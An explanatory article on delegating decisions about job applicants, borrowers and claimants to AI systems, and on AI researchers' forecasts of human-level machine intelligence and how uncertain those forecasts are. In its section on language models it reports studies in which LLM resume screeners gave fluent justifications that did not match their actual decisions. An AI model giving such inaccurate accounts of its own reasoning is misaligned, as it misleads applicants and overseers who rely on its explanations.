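# Delegating consequential decisions about people to AI systems: what experts expect and who answers for the outcome

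## What does it mean to delegate a decision about a person to an AI system?

Delegating a decision about a person to an AI system means letting the system's output determine the result, partly or entirely, where someone once had to make a judgement. Employers, banks, insurers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices all use software to help make such decisions. The practice predates the current wave of AI, since lenders have relied on statistical credit scores for decades. It now extends to many more kinds of decision, and the software may be a general-purpose language model rather than a formula designed for the job.

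A decision is consequential when it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, and a similarly serious one changes her circumstances or choices about as much. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report on automated hiring by the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office), treats the rejection of a job applicant as a decision of this sort. The main domains, with one decision from each, are:

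- hiring: whether an applicant gets an interview
- dismissal: whether a warehouse worker who misses a productivity target loses her job
- credit: whether a bank grants a mortgage
- welfare: whether an agency stops a disability payment
- health care: whether an insurer pays for a course of treatment
- criminal justice: whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail

A film recommendation does not qualify, however sophisticated the system behind it.

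### Degrees of delegation

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of grading automation by level to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, used four levels: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI helps, the AI leads and asks the person for confirmation where appropriate, or the AI works alone. For decisions about people, it helps to leave out the level with no AI and ask what happens to the decision subject (the person whose job, loan or liberty is at stake) if nobody at the organisation does anything.

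The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. The company asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete an assessment of personality traits it considers desirable. Suppose one applicant scores low and is then rejected. The scoring tool could have had any of four roles in the rejection.

1. *It supplies information.* The recruiter sees the score beside the applicant's answers and CV, reads all of it and forms his own view. The tool proposes nothing.
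2. *It recommends.* The screen shows "do not progress", and nothing happens until the recruiter accepts or overrides the suggestion.
3. *It decides unless a person objects.* The tool puts the applicant on a rejection list, and the emails go out on Friday unless the recruiter takes a name off.
4. *It decides alone.* The applicant gets the email minutes after she finishes the assessment, before anyone at the company has opened her file. She may be able to appeal, but only against a decision that has already taken effect.

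The questions, the software and the score are the same in each case. If the recruiter does nothing, the applicant is left waiting when the tool only informs or recommends, but is rejected when its output takes effect by default.

You can't tell from the company's written procedure which of these happened. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the employer has trained its manager to review every score. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The tool is only supposed to recommend, but it decides alone on the red candidates. The ICO classes their rejections as solely automated decisions, meaning decisions in which no person exercises real judgement before they take effect. The same manager may review a green candidate carefully.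 The degree of delegation therefore depends on how the decision about each person was made, and it can vary within a hiring round that uses a single tool.

The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the result before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who helped configure the scoring months earlier does not meet it, because nobody can alter a particular applicant's outcome at the design stage.

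Managers skim because reviewing 10,000 applications at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's full-time work. Saving that time is a large part of the reason for buying the tool.

Employers also misjudge what they have delegated. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, the regulator contacted 37 employers during 2025. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated ones. The ICO chose employers it already thought likely to use such tools, and the talks were voluntary, so the proportion can't be applied to the whole economy. The finding does suggest that an organisation's description of its own process is weak evidence of how much it has delegated. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, avoids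 this problem by grading systems on the strongest action each takes without a new human decision, rather than on model size or fluency.

### Rules, scores, language models and agents

The term "AI system" covers quite different kinds of software, and which kind is used affects whether anyone can predict the applicant's result or explain it to her afterwards.

With **fixed rules**, a person writes the criterion and the machine applies it. Employers in the ICO's study used yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and a "no" ended the application. Anyone who knows the rule can predict and explain the result, though the rule itself may be a bad one. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a decision, because the software evaluates nothing about the candidate. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, warn that rule-based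 screening can still fall under newer American state laws.

A **statistical score** comes from a model that the developer fits to past cases, such as earlier recruits' records and job performance. The same answers ordinarily produce the same score, so whoever holds the model can predict the result, but explaining it is harder. An honest explanation of a low score would be that people who answered as the applicant did tended to do worse in the job, which is a claim about a group and may be false of her. The developer can list the variables that lowered her score if the model uses only a handful, but may struggle to do so if it combines thousands. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts ordinary database queries, whose strange results officials can trace step by step, with an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit, which may be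 hard to explain or even reproduce. Somebody also has to choose the cut-off, and moving it a few points changes who gets through even if the model stays the same.

A **large language model** (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, can read a resume and write a verdict with reasons. Nobody has to write a scoring formula, but the result can depend on details of the request that have nothing to do with the applicant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 resumes across 14 job roles, using six formats for the judgements. Numerical scores generally tracked changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two resumes, the order of presentation significantly altered which one they chose. The choice of model also matters. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs acting as judges reached different final verdicts on 39% of resumes.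 The models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) did not always select the better-qualified candidate, and they performed worst when two resumes were similar, as those of serious contenders probably usually are.

Language models complicate explanation because they produce explanations so readily. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions often did not match the justifications given with them, so a rejected applicant could receive a fluent paragraph of reasons that does not fit the decision.

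An **AI agent**, usually an LLM with access to other software, plans and carries out several steps. A hiring agent might look up an applicant's public work, send her a follow-up question, compare her reply with those of other candidates and then issue the rejection itself. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so the outcome is even harder to predict, and an adequate explanation needs a record of the whole sequence. The lawyers on Mondaq argue that when an output is harder to anticipate, reproduce and attribute, it is also harder for a company to document whether and how that output influenced a decision.

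How much authority a system has over people need not depend on how sophisticated it is. A one-line filter that sends out rejections has much more authority over applicants than an agent that is only allowed to read files and report to a recruiter.

### Who knows what, and who answers for it

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how control and knowledge are divided among the parties in automated hiring. Counting the recruiter, the applicant's case involves four parties.

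| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the firm that builds the tool) | The model, its training data, the settings on offer | How each employer sets the tool up, and who applies |
| Deployer (the employer that uses it) | Which tool to buy, its settings and cut-offs, how much time staff get for review | The inner workings of the model |
| Reviewer (the recruiter) | The individual result, given the authority and time to change it | Why the score came out as it did |
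| Decision subject (the applicant) | Her own answers, and whether to complain or contest the result | How the tool scored her, and sometimes that it effectively made the decision |

The developer is often several firms. One may supply the parser that extracts data from resumes and another the ranking algorithm, and the employer then picks the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a resume parser that shows no bias when tested alone can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and cut-off. They argue that no single party sees enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. With language models, each company in the chain can also give the model standing instructions, known as system prompts, and *Position is Power* (2025) notes that the other companies and the users will often be unaware of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic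 AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to commercial confidentiality, which most likely keeps the organisation that is supposed to manage a risk from learning about it.

Job candidates usually know the least about the AI's role in the decision. The ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about the tools or referred them to another company's privacy policy. Many employers did not believe they were automating decisions, so they did not tell candidates about the automation.

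If the rejection turns out to be a mistake, people who ask who is responsible may mean any of three things. **Accountability** is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022), a German-language study of automated decisions in organisations, builds on a similar definition from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. **Moral responsibility** concerns blame, which depends on whether someone knew or should have known what was going wrong and could have acted differently. **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, which the law sometimes imposes on a party that is not to blame.

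The three can land in different places. The manager who only glanced at the applicant's file may deserve some blame and her would-be employer may owe the compensation, while neither of them can explain the score. (Some philosophers go further and argue that in certain cases nobody deserves the blame, which others dispute.)

### How common it is

The broadest official figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu published in 2025. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one software tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. These figures include shift-scheduling software, and the tools need not use AI, so they don't show how many firms delegate consequential decisions to AI. Across the six countries,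 14% of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, which are much closer to consequential decisions. Among managers whose firms used any algorithmic tools, the most common concern was unclear accountability after a wrong decision, which 28% reported.

Survey estimates of algorithmic management vary widely depending on the question asked. A study for the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one survey in which 42.3% of EU workers were subject to algorithmic management and another in which 14.5% of firms used it.

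Government figures come somewhat closer to measuring delegation. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact", a label for uses in which the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies classify their own systems, and the boundary is imprecise. Between 2024 and 2025 they moved 32 uses out of the most sensitive category, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agencies' reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision, which is also what the British employers said about their hiring tools.

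The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is the only official survey that sorts AI uses by degree of delegation, and it is getting old. Firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. These figures cover all of the firms' AI uses, including many that make no decisions about customers. The firms also assessed their own autonomy, and if they overstated human involvement as much as the employers the ICO looked at, the true share of fully autonomous uses is higher than 2%.

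## When do AI and robotics researchers expect machines to match human judgement?

The closest evidence on when machines will match human judgement comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do most or all human work. In the latest large survey, from December 2024, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2042 under one wording of the question and by 2098 under another. Both dates refer to human work as a whole, and neither is a forecast of when institutions will let machines make decisions. Employers and lenders already let software decide about people without waiting for it to judge as well as a good recruiter or loan officer.

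### Early surveys, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine's ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. To capture uncertainty, the survey asked for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Later surveys also used the term HLMI, but some defined it more strictly.

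The sample probably leaned towards early dates. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like abilities. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group replied at a higher rate (64%, against 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

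In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed a more senior group, the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He wrote to 193 of them and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) within ten years, while 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Walsh notes that these answers are hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's, because Etzioni asked about a more advanced level of AI and did not specify a probability.

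Walsh's survey, run in January and February 2017, is the only one here that polled robotics researchers as a separate group. His AI experts had published at one of two leading AI conferences. The roboticists were Fellows of a professional society or authors at a leading robotics conference, and he sent out questionnaires until at least 100 of them had replied. His comparison group was readers of a news article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI.

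| Group | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups gave nearly the same dates. Their 90% dates are best read as "after 2100", since 2100 was the last year they could choose. The readers' 50% date was over two decades earlier than the experts'. The readers had chosen to take part and had just read about a machine beating people at something difficult, which may have made their dates earlier. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening.

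He also asked about 70 occupations from a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, which estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation. Respondents marked whether each occupation was at risk within the next two decades. On average the roboticists marked 29.0 of the 70 as at risk, the AI experts 31.1 and the non-experts 36.5. So the experts expected roughly four in ten of these occupations to be at risk by about 2037, well over twenty years before their 50% date for HLMI. They evidently thought that particular jobs could be automated before a machine could do most jobs.

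Walsh published only the totals, not figures for individual occupations, so his results don't show whether the jobs respondents marked included ones that decide about people, such as judge or loan officer. Frey and Osborne had named the need for social intelligence as one of three barriers to automation, so respondents may have thought a judge less likely to be automated than a clerk who checks loan forms against a rule, but this is a guess.

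### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. The project's page on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also gives the number of respondents in each earlier round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds and gives the fullest account of the method.

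These surveys put the question about human-level machines in two ways, one about tasks and one about occupations. In the first, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much harder to satisfy than the definition Müller, Bostrom and Walsh used, which required machines to carry out "most human professions" "at least as well as a typical human". In the second, full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

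Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the chance rises over time, then average the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date even though none of the three put the chance by then at 50%.

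| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Not all respondents answered both questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

The forecast can also depend on how the answers are combined. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reported median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Counted from 2016, the median for a 50% chance falls in 2116, two decades earlier than the 2136 in the table, which probably comes from the averaged curve.

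The 2016 respondents and Walsh's AI experts, who answered about a year apart, both arrived at 2061, which is odd because they were asked about different levels of ability. Walsh's experts were asked about a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person, and the 2016 respondents about one that does every task better than people and for less money. The match may be a coincidence, since the samples and statistics differ. It may also mean that respondents react more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact definition they are given.

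The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. ChatGPT launched between the two rounds. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the drop. Forecasts for narrower tasks changed far less. Across the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average. Many of those dates were only a few years away, so one year was a sizeable change, but it was still proportionally smaller than the cut of about a third in the wait for HLMI.

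In every round, respondents put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Some of the gap may come from the order of the questions, because people dated FAOL only after thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. A single date quoted from these surveys depends far more on the choice between HLMI and FAOL than on the choice between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

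The December 2024 figures are the current ones, although AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, describes how the team built the sample. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied, about 10%. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less and less at these venues. That could matter a good deal if the people closest to the newest systems have different expectations from everyone else.

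By this round, researchers' forecast had moved to within three years of 2039, the year Walsh's newspaper readers gave in 2017, even though the researchers' definition was harder to meet.

### Newer forecasts

More recent forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists on AI's progress and effects. For at least one question, panelists predict what their colleagues will say about AI rather than what machines will be able to do.

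The institute itself blurred this distinction at first, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI best fits a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute first presented the 23% as the probability of that scenario, but corrected the wording after criticism. The result would have been the same if every expert had been certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, even though none of them would have expected a majority to choose it.

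Forecast dates also depend on the assumptions in the survey question. In the AI Impacts question about HLMI, respondents assume only that science continues without major disruption. Respondents told to assume that AGI will arrive before 2100 would give earlier dates. For example, someone might think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. That person would give AGI only a 30% chance of arriving by 2060 overall.

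In the newest poll of researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five. These dates are much earlier than 2042, but the definition was less demanding. AGI had to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, but it didn't have to do every task or cost less than a person. More than half of the respondents thought AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, a finding that also appears in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Since about two-thirds said AGI exists or is at most five years away, some of them must either expect the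 breakthrough within five years or have answered inconsistently.

Some forecasters outside these surveys expect an important milestone much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human team with no AI. They changed their dates after METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that AI development at Anthropic is running about twice as fast as it used to. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside can judge how convincing the estimate is. The forecast also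 comes from a few people at one organisation and covers a single occupation, which doesn't involve decisions about people such as whether to grant a mortgage.

Still, the forecasts in the big surveys may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had expected even slower progress. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert thought the best system would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a programming solution either works or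 doesn't, so this result is weaker evidence about how soon machines will be good at deciding whether a claimant is too ill to work.

### Feasibility, adoption and authority

**Feasibility** means that a machine can do a job, and **adoption** means that organisations use it to do that job. A system has **authority** when its output settles what happens to a person, either on its own or unless somebody steps in. The dates from AI Impacts concern only feasibility. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, and they told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

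FAOL is about whether machines *could be built* to do every occupation, so it could be met even if every judge and loan officer still had a job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, wrongly describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain FAOL's late date, but it contradicts the wording that respondents saw.

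Both questions also exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, and their example is being accepted as a jury member. The exclusion makes little difference for most work, but for decisions about people it may remove much of what is in dispute. When a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, a machine could in principle better estimate the risk that the defendant will abscond. But respondents had to leave out considerations such as whether the defendant is owed a hearing before another person. A researcher could therefore consistently expect HLMI by 2042 and believe that courts should never let a machine jail anyone.

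What counts as doing better is also unclear. A game of Go, one of the survey's tasks, has a winner, but people disagree about what makes a good criminal sentence or a good hire, so each respondent had to choose a standard, or perhaps didn't think about it. The 2022 and 2023 surveys offer little help on specific decisions. None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 round was a decision about someone's job, loan, benefit or liberty, and the four occupations that everyone in the FAOL group had to give dates for were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Of these, the surgeon comes closest to making such decisions, but usually needs the patient's consent.

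Portfolio cites an adoption forecast from LEAP, whose experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. An hour of assisted work could be a recruiter asking a chatbot to tidy up an email or accepting its decisions on 50 applicants, so the figure is little guide to how much authority AI will have over decisions. None of the headline dates in these surveys is a forecast of when machines will settle a given share of decisions about people.

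Employers and lenders have already given machines authority over decisions about people, long before these dates. The British employers' tools scored personality traits or sorted candidates by colour, and lenders' credit scores are older still. No respondent would have counted any of these as HLMI. An employer swamped with applications needs a tool that is cheaper than having staff read them all and whose mistakes it can live with, even if the tool doesn't beat its best recruiter at every task. When the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant bears much of the harm and the employer doesn't find out.

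A legislature could also reserve prison sentencing for human judges however capable machines become, just as juries consist of people today. Capability still matters to the choice, since a more accurate system is easier to defend and a cheaper one is more tempting to buy. But a government that delayed its rules on automated rejections until 2042, or until researchers agreed on a date, would be waiting for machines to match human judgement, which employers and lenders did not do before automating those rejections.

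## How uncertain are these dates?

The 2042 and 2098 dates are averages over very different opinions. A typical researcher's early and late dates are several decades apart, and researchers disagree with each other at least as much. Small changes in the question also move the answers by decades. Most of the figures below come from the October 2023 survey, because it has the most detailed analysis. Its 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

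### Each researcher's own range

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. Half of the respondents had to say how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, which means 2028, 2043 and 2073. For FAOL the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. (Each figure is the median for its own question, so no single person need have given all three.)

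A respondent whose answers matched the HLMI medians would put 45 years between their first and last dates, and would still see a one-in-five chance of HLMI arriving outside that range. They would think HLMI as likely to come after 2043, their 50% date, as before it, and would see a one-in-ten chance that it had not arrived by 2073. People often misread a 50% date as the year when researchers expect something to happen.

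### Disagreement between researchers

Researchers also differ about the 50% date. About 15% of those asked put it seven years away or less for HLMI, and about 15% put it 50 years away or more. To combine such answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points, giving the chance of HLMI by each year, and then average the curves year by year. Each curve is a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times, fitted by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's probabilities.

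Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana expects HLMI soon and Ben doesn't.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within 22 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 years | 10 years | 18 years | 96% |
| Ben | 30 years | 60 years | 110 years | 5% |
| Average curve | about 6 years | about 22 years | about 90 years | about 50% |

The combined 50% date is 22 years away, although Ana is nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived by then and Ben is nearly certain that it won't have. The midpoint of their own 50% dates is later, at 35 years. The average curve is also much wider than Ana's or Ben's because it combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between them.

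Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

The published graphs show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. It is calculated by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the actual respondents and recalculates the average each time. The interval therefore measures how much the average might have changed if a different set of similar people had replied. Suppose 1,000 people answered exactly like Ana and 1,000 exactly like Ben. The 95% interval for the combined date would run from about 20 to 24 years, even though nobody in the sample gave a 50% date between 10 and 60 years. With a million of each, the interval would almost vanish, but the two groups would still disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues make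 the same point about their own graph, where the 2023 interval is narrower than the 2022 one because more people replied, not because they agreed more.

Adamczewski pooled the answers on HLMI and FAOL and replaced this interval with a band covering the middle half of the respondents' individual curves. A quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. For full automation by 2103, the middle half of the estimates ran from 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because a band covering 95% of the curves would have filled almost the whole graph. On FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, and the average falls between them, where there are relatively few answers.

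The gamma curve adds some distortion. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor, but when he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made more difference, though he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

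### Wording

The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for set years, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, rather than years for set probabilities. The two forms of the question should produce the same forecast. But in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. They assigned people to the groups at random, so differences of opinion between the groups can hardly explain the doubling.

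Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a bigger effect on the dates. In 2023, the 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were about 70 years apart, although a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The raw medians show the combined effect of the two changes.

| | Respondents supplied the year | Respondents supplied the probability |
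|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% chance within 20 years |

So the median researcher gives roughly the same event either a 50% or a 2% chance of happening within 20 years, depending on how the question is asked. Of the sources of uncertainty here, this is the strongest evidence against the idea that researchers already have a date in mind when they are surveyed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, which is when small changes of wording matter most. Many respondents had designed a vision program or a robot arm, which doesn't require a view on when machines will do everything.

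The same people also change their answers over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. People whom the 2019 team contacted for the first time gave 2060, close to the 2016 result, so surveys can produce similar dates even when repeat respondents have changed their answers.

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question and that the headline should combine them. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. One of his reasons is that people quote the earlier date. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and the rest gave neither. Combining them hides the gap between the two dates, which is one of the survey's more informative findings, but a reader who sees only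 the HLMI date of 2047 doesn't learn about the gap either.

### Who replied

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Nobody knows what the other 85% think, so it is hard to say how many years their answers might add to or take off the headline date. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written by Katja Grace in 2025, gives some partial checks. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample might give a somewhat earlier date.

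A more worrying possibility is that people replied because they hold strong views on the future of AI. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, which should attract some who don't care much about the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but few of the forecasts came from people who had thought about the question at length.

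AI Impacts also defends its response rate by comparing it with the 4% it attributes to a rival survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). That paper reports 7.6%, but the two figures count different things. Of the 99,516 researchers emailed, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). In the AI Impacts survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one. The fairest comparison is therefore 14% against 5.3%, which still favours AI Impacts, but by less than its own figures imply.

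### How past forecasts turned out

None of the headline dates has arrived yet, so we can test these panels only on narrower tasks. Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts against what had happened by 2023. The table gives the year by which the median respondent thought each task had a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
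| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 panel did well. Alexander counted six tasks that it expected too early and six that it expected too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of. Levermore (2023) reached a similar conclusion using a Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21, slightly better than always saying 50%. It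 would have scored worse if its dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or correspondingly nearer (0.29), which suggests that it had no strong bias in either direction. Both graders had to judge when a machine had achieved a task, and Levermore could count only what laboratories had made public.

The 2022 panel predicted dates badly. AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the panel expected and none later, and respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already achieved some of the nine before the survey. AI Impacts kept the old questions so that it could compare the rounds, and respondents predicted that a machine would reach championship poker in 2027, eight years after one had. The question may have misled respondents, since people may assume that nobody would ask about something already done. But ChatGPT came out about three months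 after the survey closed and, by Alexander's grading, achieved five tasks that respondents had placed between four and ten years away. The order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks also had almost no relation to the actual order.

Alexander suggests that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable rather than a date. If a fairly hard task always feels about six years away, someone asked in 2016 will say 2022 and someone asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI can then do the task in 2023, the first forecast will be wrong by one year and the second by five, although both people used the same rule. The data fit this explanation about halfway, since the median task's date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. There were big exceptions in mathematics, where the date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027.

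If he is right, the good result from 2016 was partly luck, and forecasts made during periods of fast progress will tend to be too late. Todd's comparison of more recent forecasts with events supports this view, since it found that experts had again expected slower progress than occurred. But this evidence is weak grounds for correcting the 2042 date by a fixed number of years. The graded tasks were mostly games, short texts and small programs, and a forecaster's error on these may have little to do with her error on when machines will do all human work.

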